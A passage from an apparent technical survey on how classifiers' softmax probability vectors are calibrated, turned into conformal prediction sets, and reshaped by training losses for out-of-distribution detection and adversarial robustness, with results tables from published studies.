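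Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is a single best temperature if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that temperature, the average cross-entropy loss equals the average entropy of the rescaled vectors, so the vectors have the right amount of uncertainty overall. If the classifier gets every held-out example right, which can happen simply because the held-out set is too small, the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain.

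A single temperature can correct overconfidence that all classes share, but not errors specific to some classes. In the six-vector example, every vector contains the same three probabilities in a different order. Any temperature other than 1 would change the top probability from 0.6 and spoil its calibration, without correcting the differences between rows.

Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) propose in *Beyond temperature scaling*, allows a different correction for each class:

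corrected vector = softmax(W ln p + b)

Here p is the original vector, W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K numbers. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is zero and W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of b raises or lowers one class's score by a fixed amount. The off-diagonal entries of W can raise one class's probability whenever another class's is high, which helps if the network regularly mistakes the first class for the second.

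Suppose the network gives class 2 too little probability on the held-out data, and the fitted correction doubles that probability before rescaling. Vector A becomes (0.438, 0.540, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007), so the prediction changes from class 1 to class 2. Vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), becomes (0.545, 0.182, 0.091, 0.091, 0.091), and the prediction remains class 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a prediction. Because Dirichlet calibration can change predictions, it can raise or lower accuracy.

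Kull and colleagues tested a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. It passed a statistical test of whether its top probability was calibrated at the 1% level (p = 0.017), but failed the test of classwise calibration (p < 0.0001) because its probabilities were consistently off in opposite directions for classes 2 and 4. Dirichlet calibration raised the classwise p-value to 0.016.

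The table gives the classwise calibration error for four of their 14 combinations of network and dataset. Lower is better.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.416 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.424 | 0.227 | 0.240 |

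Dirichlet calibration had the lower classwise error in 11 of the 14 combinations, but the lower cross-entropy in only seven. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters to fit on about 5,000 images, so Kull and colleagues had to penalise large off-diagonal entries to prevent overfitting. Applying the same kind of correction to the logits instead of the probabilities reduced the errors by less than 1% on average, so the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes, added very little here.

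Dirichlet calibration does not guarantee a calibrated vector either, and could not fully correct the six-vector example. Classes 1 and 2 would have to become equally likely in the first and third rows, where their original probabilities differ. A linear correction that does this must give the two classes equal weight when comparing them, so it cannot also keep class 2 ahead in the fourth row and class 1 ahead in the last.

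### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a prediction set, which is a set of candidate classes for each input. In this literature, coverage means the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the correct class, not the share of inputs that the classifier answers. For 90% coverage, the procedure is:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, compute a score that is higher when the correct class fits the network's output less well. The simplest is one minus the probability of the correct class.
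3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the score that each class would have if it were correct. The prediction set contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 held-out examples, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.92, a prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.08, so the set for A has two classes and the set for B has all five.

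The guarantee requires that the new input come from the same source as the held-out examples. The score of its correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the prediction set contains the correct class. The probabilities need not be accurate, though poor ones lead to larger sets. If no two scores are equal, coverage cannot exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1), or one percentage point in this example.

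The MSP alone cannot produce such sets, because it does not identify the second most likely class. A conformal method needs at least a ranking of the classes, and the simple score above also uses each class's probability.

### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argue that applying the same cutoff to every class probability gives too little coverage on some kinds of input and too much on others. Their alternative starts from the case where the true probabilities are known. To get 95% coverage on every input, a user would then add classes from the most probable down until their total reached 0.95. Vector A needs two classes, which sum to 0.97, while vector B needs all five, because its top four sum to only 0.90. A and B have the same MSP, so the difference comes entirely from the non-maximal probabilities.

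In practice, the network's probabilities are not exact, so adaptive prediction sets (APS) replace 0.95 with a threshold learned from held-out examples. The score of a class is the total probability of all the classes ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. The random fraction keeps coverage from exceeding the target. At a threshold of 0.95, A's set leaves out its second class about 5% of the time, and B's leaves out its fifth half the time. If the network is overconfident, the correct classes tend to rank lower, and the learned threshold rises to compensate.

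Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten classes and a coverage target of 90%. On the worst-covered parts of the data, adaptive sets reached the target when built from the true probabilities and came close when built from two trained classifiers' estimates. The single-cutoff method fell well short on those parts, even with the true probabilities.

### Noisy tails and regularised sets

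Adaptive sets become very large when there are many classes. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) measured the average number of classes needed for 90% coverage on ImageNet. The fixed-size method gives sets of practically the same size for every image. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) are the method they proposed.

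| Classifier | Fixed size | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

The fixed-size method uses only the order of the classes, yet its sets were far smaller than those of APS, which uses every probability. The smallest probabilities make the APS sets large. If the ten most likely classes have a total probability of 0.97 and the other 990 share the remaining 0.03 equally, raising the threshold from 0.970 to 0.975 adds 165 classes. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the order of these unlikely classes is mostly random. If the correct class is among them for a few per cent of the held-out images, the threshold has to rise enough to admit many irrelevant classes. Liu and colleagues cut off the smallest probabilities in GEN because of the same noise.

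RAPS adds a penalty to a class's score for each place beyond a chosen rank. With a threshold of 0.95, no random term and a penalty of 0.1 for each place after the second, B's prediction set shrinks from five classes to three, while A's still has two. In practice, RAPS recalculates the threshold with the penalty included, which keeps coverage at the target. In the table, RAPS sets were 16% to 23% smaller than fixed-size sets, so the probabilities add useful information to the ranking once the penalty limits the effect of the tail.

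A strong penalty can reduce coverage on harder images. With ResNet-152 and a penalty of 0.1 per place after the fifth, prediction sets of seven to ten classes contained the correct one only 71% of the time. Easier images had higher coverage, so the average was still 90%. Without any penalty, coverage was higher for large sets, at 97% for sets of more than 100 classes and 88% for sets of at most one. A penalty of 0.001 kept coverage between 88% and 93% for sets of every size.

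### When better calibration makes sets larger

More accurate top probabilities do not necessarily give smaller prediction sets. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) compared the methods before and after temperature scaling. The table gives the results for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a 90% coverage target. The class gap is the average deviation from that target, in percentage points, among the 5% of classes that deviated most.

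| Method | Set size, before / after | Class gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 1.95 / 1.92 | 23.1 / 23.9 |
| APS | 6.34 / 11.1 | 16.0 / 13.8 |
| RAPS | 2.71 / 4.30 | 17.6 / 15.2 |

The fitted temperature was 1.23, which moved probability from the top classes into the tail. APS and RAPS add up probabilities, so they needed more classes to reach their thresholds, but their coverage became more even across classes. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that lowering the temperature makes adaptive sets smaller when the method omits the random term. A user can therefore choose one temperature for the reported probabilities and another for the prediction sets.

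The single-cutoff method produced the smallest sets but the least even coverage. If the probabilities were exact, no other method could reach the same average coverage with smaller sets on average. Adding up the sorted probabilities makes the sets larger, so it is useful mainly for spreading coverage more evenly.

### Adding the energy score

All these methods use only the softmax vector, so two inputs with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical sets. Akhavan Attar and colleagues add the energy score, the overall level of the logits that softmax removes. They multiply each class's conformal score by a positive factor:

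new score = old score × (1/β) ln(1 + exp(β × energy score))

The setting β controls the shape of the factor, which is close to the energy score when that score is large. Multiplying the scores by this factor has the same effect as dividing the threshold by it, so inputs with low energy scores get larger sets. Of the two CIFAR-100 images mentioned earlier, the network classified the one with an energy score of 32.49 correctly, but ranked the correct class 27th for the one with a score of 14.08. The second image's threshold is about 2.3 times as high as the first's. Coverage is still guaranteed because the held-out examples go through the same calculation.

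The table gives the average size of APS sets without and with the energy factor.

| Data | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.17 / 3.16 | 6.91 / 6.49 | 25.8 / 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal class sizes in training | 8.44 / 7.41 | 17.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 34.8 |
| ImageNet | 1.60 / 1.66 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 39.1 / 32.9 |
| Places365 | 7.56 / 7.11 | 14.3 / 13.0 | 46.8 / 40.7 |

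At 90% coverage, the energy factor made almost no difference on balanced CIFAR-100 and slightly enlarged the sets on ImageNet. At 99%, it made the sets 11% to 23% smaller. The level of the logits seems to help most with the hardest inputs, which matter only when the coverage target is very high. Even without the energy factor, the ImageNet sets at 90% coverage had 1.60 classes, compared with 12.3 in the work of Angelopoulos and colleagues, both for a ResNet-50. The networks or temperatures presumably differed, so set sizes from different studies are not directly comparable.

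Akhavan Attar and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-100 network on photographs of scenes, for which a large prediction set can serve as a warning. At the 90% setting, adding the energy factor increased the average APS set from 6.2 to 86.8 of the 100 classes, but the average RAPS set only from 3.7 to 5.5. This is probably because APS scores cannot exceed 1, so a threshold above 1 includes every class, while the RAPS penalty keeps rising with rank.

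### What coverage does not promise

Coverage of 90% is an average over inputs. If two equally common classes have 99% and 81% coverage, the guarantee still holds, even though the prediction sets omit the correct label for 19% of inputs in the second class. In Dabah and Tirer's ImageNet test, average coverage was within 0.1 points of the target for every method, even though coverage differed greatly between classes. Romano and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

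The guarantee also depends on new inputs resembling the held-out examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated their experiment on ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder collection of photographs of the same classes. Coverage stayed at about 90% only because they also took the held-out examples from the new collection. The average RAPS set for ResNeXt-101 grew from 2.00 classes to 6.18. A threshold set on the original, easier images would probably have been too low. If an input belongs to a class that the network was not trained to predict, no prediction set can contain the correct answer.

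### Coverage under attack

An attacker can break the guarantee by changing the test inputs while the held-out examples stay the same. Suppose the single-cutoff method includes every class with a probability of at least 0.08, and the correct class has a probability of 0.37. If a small change to the image lowers that probability to 0.05, the correct class drops out of the prediction set.

Gendler and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence based on randomised smoothing, which averages each class's score over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. They then apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to the average. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of the pixels with Euclidean length at most ε can raise the converted score by at most ε/σ. Raising the threshold by ε/σ therefore keeps the correct class in the set whenever it would have been there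 without the attack.

The larger threshold admits more classes to the prediction set. Suppose σ is twice ε and the threshold for the average score is 0.90, so a class needs an average probability of at least 0.10. The converted threshold rises from 1.28 to 1.78, which corresponds to an average score of 0.963, so a class now needs only 0.037. For an input with average probabilities of (0.84, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), the prediction set grows from one class to all five.

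Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that this guarantee was not valid. The proof requires the exact average over all possible noise, but in practice the original method averages a limited number of noisy copies, and it did not allow for the resulting error. The method still worked well in experiments.

The corrected version, RSCP+, uses the estimated average itself as the score. With N noisy copies, the estimate has a probability of at most β of being too low by more than √(−ln β / 2N), and likewise for being too high. RSCP+ allows for this error once on the original input and once on the attacked one. It also raises the target coverage by 2β to allow for the chance that either bound fails.

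These allowances can make the prediction sets useless. With 1,000 copies and β = 0.001, each allowance is 0.059. In the example above, the first allowance raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.959, accounting for the attack raises it to 0.987, and the second allowance raises it to 1.046. No score can exceed 1, so every set contains every class. With 10,000 copies, the final threshold is about 0.990, and a class needs an average probability of only about 0.010 to be included.

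Yan and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments, where RSCP+ alone returned every class. They reduced the sets in two ways. One transforms the scores so that fewer of them lie just above the original threshold, so raising it admits fewer extra classes. The other retrains the network to give correct classes better scores. The sets became up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet, which leaves about 2.3 of 10 classes, 18 of 100 and 59 of 1,000. Even at best, the ImageNet sets were far larger than the two to five classes that RAPS needed without an attacker.

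*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaces random noise with neural-network verification. A verifier computes upper and lower limits on each class's probability over every perturbation up to size ε. One version of the method applies these limits to new inputs. With a cutoff of 0.08, the set still includes a class with a probability of 0.05 if the verifier finds that its probability could be as high as 0.09 within ε of the input. The original image is within ε of the attacked one, so the set includes every class it would have included without the attack. The other version applies the verifier to the held-out examples instead and sets the cutoff from their worst possible scores, which avoids verification when the system is in use.

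Verification also works for other measures of perturbation size, such as the largest change to any one pixel. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the verified sets were close in size to ordinary conformal sets, while RSCP+ produced much larger ones. Coverage was above the target in every test. The main drawback is computation, since exact verification is slow and faster methods give looser limits, which make the sets larger.

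Later smoothing methods need less computation. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input. Its experiments also show that smoothing does not protect coverage under attack unless the method also enlarges the prediction sets. All these guarantees apply only to perturbations up to the chosen size, so a stronger attack can remove the correct class from the set.

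## Training experiments that reshape the probability vector

Ordinary training does not directly constrain how a network divides probability among the wrong classes. Several methods change the loss to add such a constraint. They train the network to give all classes nearly equal probability on unfamiliar inputs, to be less certain about every input, to give all the wrong classes equal probability, or to keep the whole vector stable when an input changes slightly. Some of these methods were proposed for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and others for defending against adversarial examples.

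### Flat vectors for outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second set of training inputs, called outliers, that differ from the familiar data. The network minimises its usual loss on familiar inputs plus λ times an outlier loss, where λ sets the balance. The outliers must not overlap with the OOD test data, so the method works only if the network learns signs of unfamiliarity that carry over to other inputs. For classifiers, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the outlier loss favours equal probabilities for all classes. It is the cross-entropy between the uniform vector and the softmax vector:

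outlier loss = −(1/K) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

With five classes, this loss is 3.06 for vector A, (0.60, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and 1.94 for vector B, (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). The uniform vector gives the minimum, ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) describes minimising this loss as equivalent to maximising entropy. The two goals have the same optimum, but they can rank other vectors differently. Vector D, (0.84, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), has an outlier loss of 2.61, which is lower than A's, but its entropy is also lower (0.66 nats compared with 0.81).

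Even so, a small step that reduces the loss always raises entropy. The loss changes with logit j at the rate pⱼ − 1/K, so gradient descent lowers the logits of classes with above-average probability and raises the others. Entropy then changes at the rate

Σⱼ pⱼ² (ln pⱼ + H)

This sum is the covariance between pⱼ and ln pⱼ when class j is drawn with probability pⱼ. Since ln pⱼ rises with pⱼ, the covariance is positive unless the vector is uniform. For A, a step of size 1 gives (0.54, 0.42, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and raises entropy from 0.81 to 0.90 nats. In practice, training changes weights that all inputs share, so entropy may not rise for every outlier at every step.

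Chan and colleagues applied this loss to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They retrained it for four epochs, each mixing 2,975 street images with 297 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. They excluded COCO photographs that showed the network's known classes, such as people and cars. The test images contained unfamiliar objects, either real obstacles on the road (LostAndFound) or objects pasted into street scenes (Fishyscapes).

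In the table, false alarms are the percentage of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, also in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, which matters here because only about 1% of all pixels are OOD.

| Test images | Score and training | False alarms | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
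| LostAndFound | MSP, ordinary | 32 | 27 |
| LostAndFound | Entropy, ordinary | 35 | 46 |
| LostAndFound | Entropy, with outliers | 9 | 76 |
| Fishyscapes | MSP, ordinary | 21 | 17 |
| Fishyscapes | Entropy, ordinary | 18 | 28 |
| Fishyscapes | Entropy, with outliers | 5 | 81 |

Outlier training improved detection far more than switching from MSP to entropy did. The table omits MSP after outlier training, so it does not show how much the non-maximal probabilities add once the network has learned to produce flatter vectors. Segmentation quality, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, but it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 with a weaker network.

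The choice of outliers also matters. Chan and colleagues found that earlier methods, which used unlabelled objects from the street images as outliers, did not generalise to these tests. COCO is more varied, and some of its objects, such as cats, resemble objects in the test data, such as dogs.

High entropy also produces false detections, so Chan and colleagues added a second classifier to decide whether each high-entropy region is a real object, using the region's shape and several summaries of its softmax vectors. With ordinary training, the best entropy threshold gave 1,242 errors on LostAndFound. Adding the second classifier at a lower threshold reduced this to 714 errors without outlier training and 598 with it, so most of the reduction did not require the new loss. However, the second classifier learned from labelled detections on other LostAndFound test images, and a user facing unknown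 objects would not have such labels.

Outlier training can also change the network's features. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes the Objectosphere loss, which shortens the feature vectors of outliers and keeps those of familiar inputs near a chosen length. According to Pearce and colleagues' formula, shorter feature vectors should give flatter softmax vectors. None of these losses guarantees low confidence on outliers that an attacker has altered, although other training methods do.

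### High entropy without outliers

The IsoMax loss, which Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) introduced in an earlier paper with the same main title, needs no outliers. The network learns a point called a prototype for each class. The logit for class i is −dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance from the input's feature vector to that prototype. Training multiplies all the logits by 10, but the finished classifier omits this factor:

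pᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

Suppose there are ten classes and an image is one unit closer to the correct prototype than to each of the others. During training, the correct class has a probability of 0.9996, so the loss is almost zero. At test time, its probability is only 0.23, and the entropy is 2.23 nats out of a possible 2.30. Even familiar images therefore get very flat vectors, so detection depends on unfamiliar images getting flatter ones.

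Macêdo and colleagues tested the loss and the entropy score separately. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over three OOD collections.

| Network and training data | Ordinary loss, MSP | Ordinary loss, entropy | IsoMax, MSP | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 97.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
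| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 87.7 | 90.2 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 88.3 | 88.2 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

Averaged over all six rows, IsoMax raised the AUROC of MSP by 7.6 points. Replacing MSP with entropy added only 0.8 points with the ordinary loss and 1.2 with IsoMax. Accuracy on familiar images stayed within 0.2 points of its level under ordinary training.

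The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the distances from that of temperature. Omitting the factor of 10 is the same as applying a temperature of 10, which by itself makes MSP depend more on the other probabilities, whereas the ordinary networks used a temperature of 1. Both seem to matter, since distances improved detection even without a scaling factor during training, but keeping the factor in the finished classifier removed the large gains. Temperature alone is unlikely to explain the result. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, IsoMax with entropy had an AUROC of 96.6%, compared with 92.8% for the method of Liang and colleagues, which combines a high temperature with small changes to the image.

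Distances also limit how confident the classifier can be. By the triangle inequality, a feature vector's distances to two prototypes cannot differ by more than the distance between the prototypes. With ten prototypes all within one unit of each other, MSP can never exceed 0.23. Hein and colleagues proved that many ordinary networks approach certainty far from the data, which this limit prevents. But a distant OOD input can still reach the same maximum as a familiar one, so the limit does not guarantee detection.

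These probabilities are deliberately too low to use as estimates of the chance that a prediction is correct. A user who needs such estimates could restore the factor of 10 and calibrate the result, while keeping the flatter vector for OOD detection. None of the tests above involved an attacker.

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) also classify inputs by comparing features with learned prototypes, and report that four additional losses are unnecessary. Removing any one of them made no statistically significant difference on CIFAR-10 over three training runs. For example, accuracy was 86.2% with a loss that widens the gap between an input's similarities to its two closest prototypes, and 86.1% without it. This loss acts on the ratio of the two largest probabilities, which that gap determines, while the other three act on features or prototypes.

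This is weak evidence about reshaping the softmax vector. Three runs can miss moderate effects, and the paper defines its full model inconsistently, at one point as a version that already omits all four losses. Ray and Srivastava report a more relevant result for a comparison method that flattens the vector by penalising variation among the logits. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, this method had an AUROC of 82.3%, compared with 77.7% for a temperature-scaled network of the same design. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.089, compared with 0.027 for the temperature-scaled network.

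### Equal probabilities for the wrong classes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, flatten only the probabilities of the wrong classes. If g is the correct class, they rescale the other probabilities to sum to one and compute their entropy:

complement entropy = −Σ_{j≠g} qⱼ ln qⱼ, where qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p_g)

If class 1 is correct, complement entropy is 0.35 nats for A and 1.39 for B, the maximum for four wrong classes. Training alternates between lowering cross-entropy and raising complement entropy. This takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training. The idea is that a correct prediction is safer when no wrong class has a probability close to that of the correct class.

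Average error rates on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.05 to 0.57 percentage points across five networks. On ImageNet, one network's error rate fell from 24.7% to 24.4%. The method removes the information about similar classes that Hinton and colleagues found useful. It also pushes the probability vectors of familiar images towards the shape of B, which Liang and colleagues found more typical of unfamiliar images, so it could make OOD detection harder.

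Chen, Wang and colleagues tested robustness mainly with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. In a white-box attack, where the attacker uses the target network's own gradients, error rates on CIFAR-10 were 59% to 70% for ordinary networks and 53% to 62% for the new ones. The new networks' error rates rose to between 55% and 66% on adversarial examples made with the ordinary networks. A well-designed white-box attack should cause at least as many errors as one transferred from another network, so the new networks' gradients were probably a poor guide for the attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the gradient of complement entropy may push the attack in the wrong direction.

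Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, combine the two steps into one loss:

loss = −p_g^α × complement entropy / ln(K − 1)

Complement entropy alone does not reward a high probability for the correct class. It is the same for B as for (0.04, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24), which gives class 1 a probability of only 0.04. The factor p_g^α corrects this. With α = 1/3, B has a lower (better) loss than the other vector, −0.84 compared with −0.34.

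The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks. The first four attacks could change each pixel by up to 4% of its range. Carlini–Wagner has no fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that succeeds.

| Attack | Ordinary loss | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | 14.8 | 41.2 |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 0.3 | 19.6 |
| Momentum iterative method, 40 steps | 0.0 | 15.4 |
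| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Most of the large gain against the one-step attack disappears against projected gradient descent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if none of them succeeds. By that measure, accuracy in the first four rows cannot exceed 5.9%. The momentum attack also hardly improved when allowed much larger changes. With a limit of 20% of the pixel range, it left 12.7% of images correctly classified, while projected gradient descent left 1.7%.

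Chen, Liang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify attacked images correctly. Adding the loss, which flattens the probabilities of the wrong classes, raised accuracy under projected gradient descent only from 41.50% to 41.57%. Reverse cross-entropy is also meant to flatten these probabilities, but it is used with a detector for attacked inputs.

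### Weak gradients without robustness

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 is a simple way to produce it. The predictions stay the same, so the same altered images still fool the network. But a gap of 0.5 between the top two logits becomes 500, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds every wrong class's probability to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then zero, and an attack that follows it cannot move. An attacker who knows about the change can divide the logits by 1,000 or, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, work with the differences between logits.

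Nonzero gradients can also point an attack in the wrong direction. If the loss rises and falls sharply around an image, the best direction at the starting point may be wrong a short distance away. Taking more steps helps because the attack recalculates the direction at each step.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, studied this problem in networks trained to be less certain about familiar images. Their entropy-maximisation loss is cross-entropy minus twice the vector's entropy. With ten classes, this loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.33 and each of the others 0.074. They compared it with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a fixed target vector, and chose a target with almost the same probabilities.

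The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Ordinary loss | Entropy maximisation | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | <0.1 | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| The same attack, transferred from an ordinary network | 7.6 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
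| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | <0.1 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | <0.1 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

Entropy maximisation left only 5.0% of images correctly classified after 40 steps of the white-box attack and 13.3% after the transferred attack, although it seems to protect more than a third of them against ten white-box steps without reducing ordinary accuracy. Jin and colleagues also tried 10,000 random changes to each image that had withstood the gradient attack, and found adversarial examples for about 6% of these images with entropy maximisation and 15% with label smoothing. ADP, an ensemble method that includes an entropy term, was also weak against longer attacks, with accuracy falling from 21.4% after ten steps to 1.9% after 40.

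Measurements of the networks help explain the failure. Dividing the correct logit's lead by how steeply the logits change with the pixels gives a rough estimate of the distance to the class boundary. Entropy maximisation raised this ratio from 0.19 to 2.81, compared with 0.64 for an adversarially trained network. Yet under a 20-step attack, the network trained with entropy maximisation was right only 16.6% of the time, while the adversarially trained one was right 59.1% of the time.

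The estimate assumes that the logits change at a steady rate, which was far from true for the network with entropy maximisation. Under attack, the difference between the actual and predicted changes in its logits was 52.5 times the predicted change, compared with 4.6 times for the adversarially trained network. A small gradient at the original image was therefore a poor predictor of how the logits changed nearby.

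### Matching vectors under attack

Adversarial training usually teaches the network the correct label for each attacked image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, instead developed TRADES, which uses the label only for the original image and makes the attacked image's whole vector match the original's:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

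Here x is the original image, y is its label, and x′ is any altered version within the size limit. The maximum is too hard to find exactly, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. β controls the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness.

Zhang and colleagues derived the method by splitting the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a class boundary for an attack to succeed. The first term of the loss addresses the ordinary errors, and the second moves boundaries away from the images.

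Matching uses all the probabilities, so it penalises changes that leave the prediction and MSP the same. For example, if an attack changes A to (0.60, 0.01, 0.37, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is 1.30 nats. The divergence also depends on its direction. If the original vector is (0.98, 0.02) and the attacked one is (0.50, 0.50), the formula above gives 0.60 nats, while the reverse gives 1.27. Jin and colleagues write TRADES with the reverse direction, so implementations may not all penalise the same changes equally.

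Jin and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training and with adversarial training plus their entropy term. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Each limit is the largest change allowed to a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. All the networks were trained with a limit of 8.

| Attack and limit | Adversarial training | With entropy term | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 87.9 | 84.0 |
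| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps, 8 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps, 8 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps, 8 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps, 16 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 15.3 |

Moving from 10 to 40 steps reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 points for all three methods, compared with 32 points for entropy maximisation alone. TRADES was the most robust in both 40-step tests at the training limit, but the least accurate on ordinary images. Jin and colleagues set β to 3, half the value that Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10, so the table may understate how robust TRADES can be.

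The entropy term helped most against changes larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the 40-step attack with a limit of 8 was 26.1% with the entropy term, compared with 22.6% for TRADES and 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Two checks suggested that gradient masking did not explain the results. Random search found no successful attack on the images where the gradient attack had failed, and accuracy fell to zero when the attack could make large enough changes.

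Jin and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that used smoothed labels to match the network's flatter outputs. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, accuracy was 45.05% with the entropy term and 45.21% with TRADES. With a limit of 16, accuracy was about 7 points higher with the entropy term than with ordinary adversarial training.

Such results need outside confirmation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences, several of which reshape a network's outputs, even though the original studies had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. The evidence for TRADES includes a public contest, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where an entry based on it came first out of about 2,000 submissions. The average change needed to fool that entry was 11.41% larger than for the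 runner-up.

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later extended the matching idea. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both, and penalises differences between the resulting vectors. TRADES itself is still a standard point of comparison. For example, *SORA* (2026), which studies faster adversarial training, includes it with a β of 6 and ten attack steps. The continued use of TRADES does not show that matching whole vectors is still among the best defences.

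It is also unclear how much the non-maximal probabilities contribute to TRADES's results, because TRADES differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways. It matches whole probability vectors, and it uses labels only for the original images. A direct test would match only the correct class's probability and keep the rest of the training the same.

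## Adversarial tests of attack detectors that read the vector

An attack detector rejects inputs that look suspicious without changing the classifier, whereas training a network to resist attacks does change it. The detectors below compute a score from an input's softmax vector, or from several vectors for the same input, and reject the input when the score crosses a threshold.

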